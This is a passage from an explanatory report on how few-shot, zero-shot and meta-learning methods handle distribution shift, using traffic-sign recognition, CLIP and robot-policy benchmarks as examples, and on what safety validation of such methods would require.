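# Zero-shot, one-shot, few-shot and meta-learning under distribution shift, and how they can be validated for safety-critical use

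## How data change, and what verification and validation require

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect inputs, pair them with the right answers (labels), and adjust the model's numerical parameters (weights) until its outputs mostly match the labels. They then test the model on held-back examples to estimate how often it will be right in use. This estimate is good only while the data in use resemble the test data, and often they stop doing so. For example, a camera system trained on daylight pictures may have to work at night. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data engineers used to build a model and the data it receives in use.

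Collecting and labelling a large new dataset after every change is slow, and for rare or dangerous situations it may be impossible. Four families of methods try to use less labelled data. Zero-shot learning predicts for new classes or conditions without any labelled examples of them. One-shot learning adapts from a single labelled example per class or task, and few-shot learning adapts from a handful. Meta-learning trains a model over many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. All of them start from a base model, which is the model after training. A fixed adaptation procedure combines the base model with any information from the new conditions, and the input-output behaviour that results from one use of the procedure is an adapted model. The labelled examples used for adaptation form the support set, and an input the adapted model must then predict on is a query.

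*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, describes assurance as setting requirements and assumptions, then checking that the system works correctly at every moment under those assumptions. With a learned system, nobody writes most of the assumptions down. They are implicit in the architecture and training data, while assumptions about where the system may operate are implicit in the test data. In some uses, the assumptions are expected to change, and the survey says researchers developed zero-shot, one-shot, few-shot and meta-learning techniques to "maintain correct functionality" in those uses. It adds that these approaches must still develop into a systematic, process-oriented methodology suitable for verification and validation, the checks that safety engineers carry out before a system goes into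 service.

This is the methods' undisputed aim, but whether they achieve it has to be tested. In January 2026, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, still called the techniques "promising". The 2024 survey is also in some tension with itself. When an assumption fails, it allows engineers either to narrow the system's scope until the assumption holds again or to change the method to cope with the new situation. The four families are ways of changing the method. Yet Ullrich and colleagues object to cars that learn continuously on the road, because a car's safety would then depend on how its owner had used it. They want the whole fleet to behave the same way, with regular updates learned offline. The same objection could apply to a car that adapts from a few local examples, unless every car in the fleet adapts from the same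 examples.

### Four ways the data can change

Take a traffic-sign recogniser that has won approval in one country, and suppose its maker now ships the cars to another. Write $X$ for the camera image and $Y$ for the right label. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of meeting each image together with each label; let $P$ stand for the home country and $P'$ for the new one. Distribution shift is then just $P'(X,Y) \neq P(X,Y)$. That is too coarse to act on, so statisticians split the joint distribution into factors, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out the two ways of doing it:

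$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Each standard type of distribution shift holds one factor fixed while the other changes, as in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

The new country has more fog. This is covariate shift, "covariate" being the statistician's word for an input:

$$P'(X)\neq P(X),\qquad P'(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid X)$$

The images can change while the correct label for any given image stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list causes that include fog or rain heavier than the maximum designers anticipated, blurred cameras and unbalanced sampling. Redrawn pictograms have a similar effect. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) tested classifiers trained on one pictogram design on signs with another,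 and accuracy fell by about 15% to 23%. The study suggests that the networks may tell signs apart by small, meaningless details, which works only while the drawings stay the same. Such design differences are common. *TSCLIP* (2024), which pools sign images from ten regions, shows that even Stop and No Parking signs look different from place to place.

The mix of signs differs too. A mountainous country puts up more warnings about bends and falling rocks. This is label shift (some authors write "prior probability shift" or "target shift"):

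$$P'(Y)\neq P(Y),\qquad P'(X\mid Y)=P(X\mid Y)$$

Each sign looks as it did at home, and only the frequencies change. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that statistical learning gets its low average error partly by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, so error rates go up when the rare cases become common. The report's example is a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then moved to a hospital for military veterans.

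Then there is the familiar sign with a different meaning. A red ring around the number 50 means 50 miles per hour in Britain and 50 kilometres per hour in France. A British recogniser that drives on to a French road and keeps its old reading will allow about 80 km/h. In concept shift the relation between input and label changes while the inputs do not:

$$P'(Y\mid X)\neq P(Y\mid X),\qquad P'(X)=P(X)$$

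Whether this counts as a shift depends on what the engineers chose as $Y$. If the label is the speed the car may drive, the same image now needs a different label, whereas the label "a ring with 50 in it" would still be correct. A monitor that checks only images cannot detect the change, because the images are the same as before.

Finally the car meets a sign that does not exist at home. For this new class $k$,

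$$P(Y=k)=0,\qquad P'(Y=k)>0$$

*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) studies a version in which the known classes look the same, so $P'(X\mid Y)=P(X\mid Y)$ for each of them, but their frequencies may change. A classifier that has to pick from its list of known signs will misclassify a new one, however clear the picture is. The terminology is not settled. Hodge and colleagues count new classes as label shift, whereas *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls them semantic shift and treats label shift separately.

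A real border crossing brings several of these changes at once, and tests tend to measure their combined effect. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces the TS-1M benchmark, imitates such a crossing fairly well by holding out whole regions. Before testing on a region, it removes from training both the target dataset and any images from that region in the other datasets. A poor score on such a test would show that the transfer failed, but further work would be needed to find out whether the drawings, the weather or the frequencies caused the failure.

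### Why causal direction decides what stays stable

Each formula above holds some quantity fixed. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) offers a causal justification for doing so. It assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. $P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})$ then contains no information about $P(\text{cause})$, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. This independence generally fails in the reverse direction, because $P(\text{cause}\mid\text{effect})$ and $P(\text{effect})$ both depend on $P(\text{cause})$ and $P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})$.

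Some models predict effects from causes. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) mentions Newton's second law as the kind of relation such a model would learn. When $X$ causes $Y$, $P(Y\mid X)$ is the mechanism and should survive a change in the inputs, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the prediction rule may still need adapting. With finite data, training favours simple functions that fit well where training inputs were dense, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

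Recognition runs the other way. Their example is a handwritten digit: someone intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. In the same way the sign by the road produces the picture in the camera, so the recogniser predicts a cause from its effect. Now the stable quantity is $P(X\mid Y)$, and $P(Y\mid X)$, which is what a recogniser outputs, moves whenever the frequencies of the signs move. If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' rule gives the repair:

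$$P'(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)\,P'(y)}{\sum_{z}P(x\mid z)\,P'(z)}$$

For example, suppose a distant, blurred speed sign could be a 30 or an 80, and an 80 produces this blur twice as often as a 30 does. In the home country the two signs are equally common, so the probability of an 80 is 2/3 and the recogniser should read 80. In the new country there are nine 30s for every 80, so the probability that the same image shows an 80 falls to $(2\times 0.1)/(2\times 0.1+1\times 0.9)\approx 0.18$. An unadapted recogniser would still read 80 and be wrong about four times in five on such images, even though the signs look the same as before. Correcting for the new sign frequencies does not help with a new class, because the correction needs $P(x\mid y)$ for a sign that was not in the training data.

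Fog changes how a sign turns into a picture, so strictly it changes $P(X\mid Y)$. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that the covariate-shift assumption still holds when the label causes the input, if the input fully determines the label. Light fog meets this condition because a 50 is still legible as a 50. In dense fog the camera records a grey disc that could be any of several signs, and the probability of each sign given a grey disc need not be the same as at home, where grey discs came mostly from, say, dirty lenses. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises existing theory for treating every label as a fixed function of the input, since label noise and hidden common causes occur often in practice. Anyone who argues that fog is only covariate shift therefore has to say how much fog, and show that signs stay readable up to that point.

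*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) notes that real inputs often mix causes of the label with effects of it, and expects only some subset of them to have a stable relation to $Y$. A recogniser that also looks at the road layout would have mixed inputs, since the layout is one reason the authorities put a sign there and the picture is an effect of the sign being there. The independence assumption can also fail. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge cases, described earlier by Storkey, in which both the causes and the mechanism change because the datasets differ in some common cause. A national border looks like such a case, because a different road authority chooses both where the signs go and how to draw them.

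### What each family receives, changes and assumes

The four families differ mainly in how much information they receive about the new conditions. They also differ in what they alter, since an adaptation procedure may update the model's weights, or leave them unchanged and put the new information in the input alongside the query. When that information consists of examples, the second approach is called in-context learning, which is a way of doing one-shot or few-shot learning rather than a fifth family.

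| Family | Receives from the new conditions | Changes | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot learning | Nothing, or a description of the new class (words, a template picture) | Nothing, or the input | Descriptions and images match up in the new conditions as they did in training |
| One-shot learning | One labelled example per class or task | The input or the weights | The one example is typical of its class and has the right label |
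| Few-shot learning | A few labelled examples per class or task | The input or the weights | The support set and the later queries come from the same conditions |
| Meta-learning | Usually a few labelled examples, sometimes nothing | The base model's weights during training; the input or the weights in use | The new task comes from the task distribution, the population that supplied the training tasks |

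The last row includes "sometimes nothing" because researchers use the term "meta-learning" differently. Ullrich and colleagues class it with domain generalisation, whose methods train on several sets of conditions and see no data from the target. Much other work uses meta-learning to prepare a model to learn from a small support set. In both cases, the training tasks have to resemble those the model will face later.

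The table already rules out some methods for some of the four changes on the road. A method that receives nothing from France cannot get the French 50 right, because the sign looks the same as one in its training data, where it is labelled with the British meaning. A one-line description ("limits are in kilometres per hour") would be enough, and so would one labelled example, provided that the adaptation procedure generalises from it to 30 and 70. Descriptions look most useful for unknown signs. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) presents a method that recognises signs across countries from clean template pictures and written descriptions, with no training images from the new country. It identifies the gap between a clean template and a real sign in traffic as a central difficulty.

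A support set with five pictures of every road sign contains no information about how often each sign appears by the road, so changes in those frequencies have to be estimated from another source. For example, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) estimates the new frequencies from the outputs of an existing classifier, even if that classifier is biased or inaccurate.

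### What safety engineers ask for

The National Academies define a system as safety-critical when its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Whether a system is safety-critical therefore depends on how its output is used. Ullrich and colleagues observe that sign recognition currently informs the driver, for example through a head-up display, but does not take decisive control of the car. If the same output set the car's speed, misreading a 30 sign as an 80 would be a hazard. Engineers assess risk by combining how often a harm would occur with how severe it would be, and call a system safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates, even if it is not zero.

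The acceptable failure rate for critical subsystems is very low. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below $10^{-9}$ that existing software standards make possible for such subsystems, and consider the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. Traffic signs are no easier to recognise. ResNet50, a standard image network, classified 92.6% of test images correctly on TS-1M. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a car captures each sign in many frames and may have a map to check against, so an error on one image need not cause the car to fail. But the surrounding system has to make up the difference, so its designers need to know how often and under which conditions the recogniser errs.

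*Verification* is checking whether a system or component meets its specification, and *validation* is checking whether it is fit for its purpose in the real world. A recogniser whose specification says that a ring with 50 means 50 miles per hour can pass verification on a French road but fails validation there, because the specification is wrong for France, where speed limits are in kilometres per hour.

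Verification and validation both refer to an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to operate, such as which roads, which weather and which country's signs. The guarantees don't hold outside it. However, a system can meet shifted data without leaving its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, but the detector may also fail on a rare European sign that is inside the domain and has only a handful of training images. The National Academies argue that on open roads a system will meet novel objects even within its stated domain, so defining the domain carefully does not remove the problem.

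This work produces a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for such a case, with evidence and reasoning behind each safety claim. Hodge and colleagues stress that developers must keep the case up to date for as long as the system operates, because the environment will keep changing after approval.

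Engineers usually plan this work with the V-model. The left arm of the V covers requirements and design, first for the whole system and then for its parts. Engineers build the system at the bottom of the V, then test it on the right arm against those requirements, starting with the parts and ending with the whole. They work in this order because an error costs far more to fix late in the process than at the requirements stage.

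A learned component changes the content of every stage. On the left arm of the V, the National Academies propose a catalogue of scenarios, such as a sign at dusk, in fog or half behind a branch, that together cover the domain. A learned component has training examples in place of a written functional specification, so for each scenario the designers must say how much data it needs and how varied those data must be. At the bottom, the team collects the data, trains the model and calibrates it, so that answers it gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. On the right arm, a separate team uses its own data to measure the error rate in each scenario. It also looks for shortcuts like that of one animal classifier, which recognised bears by the snow behind them. Even these tests cannot check every assumption. Test engineers can hold back a few unfamiliar objects and see whether the system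 flags them, but nobody can check before deployment that those objects are representative of the ones it will encounter.

An adapted model does not exist until after the right arm of the V-model has ended. The conventional answer is to repeat the cycle, and the National Academies want open-world systems to have an outer loop that does this: detect the new kind of object, collect training and verification data for it, retrain, and adjust the rest of the system. The checks must be repeated too, because fine-tuning voids earlier proofs, according to the 2024 survey. One-shot and few-shot methods are attractive because they avoid most of the data collection, but verification would also have used that data. Five labelled pictures of an unknown sign may be enough for a recogniser to adapt. If it then reads five more pictures correctly, an error rate as high as 45% is still compatible with the result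 at 95% confidence.

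## Zero-shot learning: no examples from the new conditions

A zero-shot method does not have even those five pictures. It needs other information about the unknown sign, usually a description, and a way to compare that information with the camera image.

### Lists of attributes

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, studied the case where none of the test classes appear in the training data. A person describes each new class by its attributes, such as shape or colour, instead of supplying example images. In the simplest version, engineers train one classifier per attribute on images of the old classes. The system runs these classifiers on a new image and picks the new class whose description best matches the results. Engineers can add another class by listing its attributes, without further training.

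Suppose our recogniser is used in a country with moose warnings. It has seen triangles, red borders and pictures of animals before, but never all on one sign. The attribute classifiers give probabilities of 0.9 for a triangle, 0.95 for a red border and 0.8 for an animal. If we treat these as independent, the moose warning scores $0.9\times0.95\times0.8\approx0.68$. A road-works sign, another new red-bordered triangle but without an animal, scores $0.9\times0.95\times0.2\approx0.17$, so the recogniser picks the moose warning. It cannot tell a moose warning from a deer warning, because both have the same description under these three attributes. It would also go wrong if the "animal" classifier had learned to respond to something that merely accompanied animals in training, such as a yellow background.

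Lampert and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset they assembled, with over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. Later results on its successor, AwA2, show how such a test can go wrong. ISTA, the Austrian research institute that distributes the data, lists an accuracy of 58.7% for the one-classifier-per-attribute method on the original division into training and test animals, and 46.1% on a newer division. The method took its image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose labeled images included some of the "unseen" animals in the original division. ISTA now tells users of such features to use only the newer division. The overlap may not explain the whole 12.6-point gap, since the newer test animals may also be harder to classify.

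### CLIP: class names in place of attribute lists

Somebody has to choose the attributes and fill in the table. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, removed that step by learning the link between images and ordinary text. Their model, OpenAI's CLIP, has two encoders. One turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, the other turns a piece of text $t$ into a vector $g(t)$ of the same length, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well image and text match:

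$$c(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

The training data were 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. At each step the team took a batch of $N=32{,}768$ pairs and computed the similarity of every image to every text. They then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. This is contrastive training, and its loss is

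$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,c(x_i,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s\,c(x_i,t_j)}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,c(x_i,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s\,c(x_j,t_i)}}\right]$$

The first term rewards picking the right text for an image, and the second rewards picking the right image for a text. The scale $s$ is also learned, capped at 100. Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to write the caption word by word, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes far more slowly.

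To classify images, an engineer writes a short text $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a 30 speed limit sign". The text encoder converts each into a vector once, and the system stores the results. For a new image it computes the similarity to each stored vector and turns the similarities into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s\,c(x,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s\,c(x,t_j)}}$$

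Suppose there are two labels, 30 and 80, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the first and 0.28 to the second. With $s=100$, the difference of 0.02 becomes 2 in the exponent, and $e^2\approx7.4$, so the probabilities are $7.4/8.4\approx0.88$ and 0.12. If rewording the first label lowers its similarity to the image by 0.02, both labels get a probability of 0.5, even though the image and the weights haven't changed. In this report's terms, the two encoders are the base model, and the encoders together with a particular list of texts are the adapted model, so every edit to the list makes a new adapted model.

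Wording matters in practice as well. Writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name added 1.3 points to CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. Bare names can also be ambiguous: ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. The released version of the German traffic-sign benchmark did not seem to include class names at all, so Radford's team had to supply them. (A footnote admits that he learned more about German traffic signs than he had expected to.)

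Like any classifier with a fixed list of labels, CLIP has to give one of them even to a sign that is not on the list, and it can do so with high confidence. Suppose such a sign has a similarity of only 0.20 to "30" and 0.17 to "80". The softmax depends only on the difference between the two, so the probability of "30" is $e^3/(e^3+1)\approx0.95$. This is higher than the probability the recogniser gave "30" for the real 30 sign. Any rule for rejecting unknown classes, covered in a later section, therefore has to use more than this probability.

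CLIP did poorly on several tasks that matter for safety. Radford and colleagues list recognising German traffic signs, estimating the distance to the nearest car and detecting tumours in lymph nodes. A small version of CLIP, trained on about 15 million image-text pairs, identified only 7.0% of the German signs correctly from class names. A simple classifier fitted to labelled sign images, using the same image encoder unchanged, reached 72.5%. The image vectors therefore contained much of the information needed to tell the signs apart, but comparing them with the class names did not extract it.

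### CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet

Lampert and colleagues used "zero-shot" to mean that the classes were new. Radford and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any dataset the model was not trained on, even if its training data included many objects of the same kinds. In this broader sense, a zero-shot test on ImageNet measures how well a model handles distribution shift more than how well it handles new classes. CLIP became known for its results on this kind of test.

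Several image sets share ImageNet's classes but differ in other ways. ImageNetV2 contains new images collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R has paintings, patterns and other renditions. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from odd angles. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ResNet-50, a standard network, gets wrong. The figures below are accuracies in per cent that Radford and colleagues reported, and are now dated. The EfficientNet was one of the best ImageNet-trained networks of the time.

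| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 88.9 | 72.3 | 77.2 |
| CLIP's features with a classifier fitted to ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 57.4 | 84.2 | 66.2 | 75.3 |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3 | 80.2 | 47.6 | 74.7 | 68.5 | 84.9 |

The EfficientNet loses 41 points on sketches and zero-shot CLIP loses 16. Comparing drops like this is slightly unfair, though, because models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the shifted sets. *Effective robustness*, a measure that Taori and colleagues had proposed in 2020, corrects for this. One first fits a curve $\beta$ through many ordinary ImageNet models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted data $D_2$ from accuracy on the original data $D_1$. The effective robustness of a new model $m$ is whatever accuracy it has beyond that prediction, which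 Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write as

$$\rho(m)=\mathrm{acc}_{D_2}(m)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{D_1}(m)\big)$$

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so a model with CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet should get roughly 64% there. CLIP got 70.1%, which makes its effective robustness about 6 points. Averaged over seven shifted sets, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. Much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted a classifier to ImageNet's labelled images, as the table's second row suggests and the next section explains.

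Researchers had tried for years to achieve this advance by other means. But effective robustness only compares a model with other models. CLIP's result on sketches is excellent by this measure, yet CLIP still misclassifies two sketches in five, and a safety case has to use that error rate.

### Where the robustness came from

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so its results alone could not show which difference made it robust. This matters to a validator because the next image-text model should also be robust if the cause is training on language, but if the cause is the particular images in the training set, robustness has to be checked again for every new dataset.

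Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, language during training, language at test time, and the contrastive loss. They found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained two models on those images, one from the text in CLIP's manner and one from ordinary class labels. The model trained on text was no more robust than other ImageNet models with the same accuracy. They also trained a network on 15 million captioned Flickr images without using the captions, then fine-tuned it with class labels found by simple word matching in the captions. This came close to CLIP's results on the same data without a language model. Earlier work had ruled out size by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness, which left the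 distribution as the explanation. On this account, language helped only indirectly, by making it possible to train on a very varied collection of unlabelled images.

I find the argument convincing for the models Fang and colleagues trained, but the best of those trained on the captioned ImageNet images reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Applying the conclusion to a model with 76% requires assuming that the same pattern holds at higher accuracy.

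The web images in CLIP's training distribution may have included near-copies of the test images, which could explain its robustness. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. Models trained on the remaining images did not get significantly worse, and they remained far more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy, so close resemblance to the test images cannot be the whole explanation. However, because the cut-off was relative to ImageNet, the remaining images could still include plenty of sketches, as long as none were too similar to the test sketches.

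Radford and colleagues' results suggest that zero-shot accuracy depends heavily on whether the training data contain images of the right general kind. They trained the same small model on two collections of equal size, one from Flickr and one from their wider web search. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost the same, at 29.6% for the Flickr model and 30.0% for the other. But the Flickr model did much better on flowers (48.6% against 21.7%) and worse on models of car (3.8% against 10.9%). They guess that the flower result arose because photographers on Flickr take many pictures of flowers. The effect of training data is even clearer with handwritten digits. Full-size CLIP read 88.4% of the digits in the MNIST benchmark correctly, while a simple classifier working on raw pixels got 92.5%. When the team searched CLIP's 400 million training images, they found almost none that looked like MNIST.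 They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the brittleness of deep learning, and instead works around it by training on so many images that most data are no longer new to it.

Shared shortcuts are another worry. Radford and colleagues point out that a model never trained on ImageNet can still exploit ImageNet's accidental patterns if the same patterns occur in its own training data. For example, photographs of bears in snow appear on websites as well as in benchmarks, and a model that recognises the snow instead of the bear could pass a test made of such photographs.

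### Robot policies that work "zero-shot"

In control, "zero-shot" usually means that the system gets neither examples nor a description of the new conditions. *CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent in one small grid world with holes in the floor and then runs it, unchanged, in a different layout. To handle the shift, it shows the agent only the cells around it or its distance to the nearest objects. An agent that sees the whole map can memorise where the holes are, but one with this limited view has to learn something it can use in other layouts.

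The same kind of memorising occurs in much larger systems. A vision-language-action model controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup". Many of these models score above 90% on LIBERO, a commonly used set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and scenery. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

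In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies, keeping the tasks the same and changing one thing at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise or the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the policies.

| Policy | Standard test | Camera | Arm pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
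|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Four of these policies score within three points of each other on the standard test. When the camera is moved, their scores range from 4.3% to 59.7%, and a buyer could not have used the standard scores to predict which policies would do better.

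The high numbers in the table need to be interpreted as carefully as the low ones. OpenVLA-OFT copes with reworded instructions because it hardly uses the words. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate barely changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the arm tended to go for the original object. The policy's robustness to lighting is less misleading, because the camera on the wrist is close to the object and changes in the room's lighting affect its picture less. With all cameras blacked out, policies failed almost completely, but with only the outside camera blacked out, three of them still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts.

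Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour with cruder tests. They swapped the target object for an unrelated one, removed it, or replaced the instruction with random letters. The arm made nearly the same movements each time, and in one case closed its gripper where the salad dressing had been. When they moved the object, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 of the simulator's units. A newer policy, π0.5, tolerated displacements up to about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues also report that paraphrasing an instruction can make policies fail, which is hard to reconcile with policies behaving almost the same when given random letters. Differences between policies may partly explain this, since rewording lowered OpenVLA's score by 50 points in Fei and colleagues' test but OpenVLA-OFT's by only 16.

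Results from 2026 are better, but the gains are uneven. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) trains the policy to express its movements relative to what it currently sees instead of in fixed room coordinates, an idea similar to the cropped grid world. On LIBERO-Plus, this policy succeeds 69.7% of the time with the camera moved, 66.0% with a changed arm pose and 98.3% under changed lighting. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports large gains under visual changes, but reworded instructions and the arm's starting pose remain separate causes of failure. It calls all its LIBERO-Plus tests zero-shot because the policies trained only on the original LIBERO tasks.

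Performance also depends on how severe a perturbation is, which a single score per perturbation doesn't show. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each perturbation at three strengths. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 63%, 46% and 29% of attempts as the camera moved further, and in 61%, 56% and 42.5% as typing errors in the instruction got worse. But its success rate rose from 72% to 81.5% as the distracting-object perturbation got stronger, so a stronger perturbation doesn't always make the task harder.

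These tests all ran in simulation, and a real robot would meet several of the changes at once. But the experimenters knew exactly what the policies had seen in LIBERO and could change one thing at a time, which was not possible in the ImageNet comparisons.

### Was the condition in the training data?

"Zero-shot" means that developers supplied no labelled examples after training. The term does not cover what data the model was trained on, which a validator also needs to know. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with five people at naming 37 breeds of cat and dog. Without examples, the people got 54% right and CLIP got 93.5%. After seeing one picture of each breed, the people got 76%. Pets were common in CLIP's training data, so it is doubtful that CLIP and the people started with equally little information.

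The obvious check is to search the training data for copies of the test images. Radford and colleagues did this for 35 test sets and found that typically 2.2% of the test images had a near-duplicate among the 400 million training images. The duplicates rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, but the team acknowledges that it could not measure how many duplicates its detector had missed. A duplicate search would also find only copies of a particular photograph of a moose sign, whereas the validator wants to know whether the training data contained a useful number of images of moose signs at dusk in the rain. Information about the test tasks can also leak in during development. The team repeatedly consulted validation sets with thousands of labelled examples while developing CLIP, which it concedes is unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting.

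If the validator does establish that the condition was absent, it also matters how it was absent. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes inputs that were rare in training from inputs that never occurred. Among those that never occurred, it identifies new combinations of familiar parts, like the moose warning with its familiar triangle, border and animal. The paper shows that a model can sometimes handle an input outside its training range by treating it as such a combination. For example, suppose a robot arm has learned to reach goals in one region and must now reach a goal $x$ beyond it. The method picks a familiar goal $x'$ such that the difference $\Delta x=x-x'$ is also familiar from pairs of training goals. It then predicts the action as $f(\Delta x)\cdot g(x')$, where $f$ and $g$ are learned functions with vector outputs.

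Under three conditions, and provided the training error is already small, they prove that

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}\times\kappa^2\left(1+64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

The correct answer must have this product form, with $M$ as a limit on its size. The training data must cover the parts and enough of their combinations, and $\kappa$ grows as that coverage gets thinner. The familiar combinations must also be varied enough to determine $f$ and $g$, which $\sigma$ measures. Nobody knows how to check these three conditions for a photograph of a road sign. The result is encouraging in principle because it gives a guarantee with no examples from the new region, but the guarantee can be very weak. With $\kappa=3$, the smallest value the definition allows, and $M=\sigma$, the test error could be 585 times the training error.

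In practice, the validator has to test in the new conditions. To show with 95% confidence that a recogniser misreads a new sign less than 1% of the time, the validator needs 299 independent labelled pictures of the sign, all read correctly, even though the developer needed no such pictures to build the recogniser.

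## One-shot and few-shot learning: a handful of labelled examples

Engineers can use five labelled pictures of the new sign in two ways. They can leave the network's weights as they are, store the pictures, and classify each new camera image by comparing it with the stored ones. Or they can fine-tune the network, which means training some or all of its weights a little further on the pictures. (In-context learning has its own section.) Either way, the adapted model depends on which five pictures the engineers happened to get.

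### Comparing a query with stored examples

Comparison methods rely on an embedding $f$, a network that turns an image into a vector. Engineers train it on many old classes so that images of the same class get vectors that are close together, and hope this also holds for new classes.

In a Siamese network, the training task is to tell whether two images show the same class. In use, a query gets the label of the nearest stored example. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, trained instead on the task that the network would later face. At each step they drew a few classes, a small support set and some queries, and adjusted the weights to improve the answers to the queries. Their matching network lets every support example $x_i$ vote for its own label $y_i$, and examples that resemble the query $x$ get more weight:

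$$P(y=k\mid x,S)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}a(x,x_i),\qquad a(x,x_i)=\frac{e^{c(x,x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{c(x,x_j)}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two embedded images, much as in CLIP but with a picture in place of the text.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, replaced the vote with an average. If $S_k$ is the set of support examples for class $k$, the prototype of the class is the mean of their vectors:

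$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k}f(x_i)$$

The probability of each class then depends on the squared distance from the query to each prototype:

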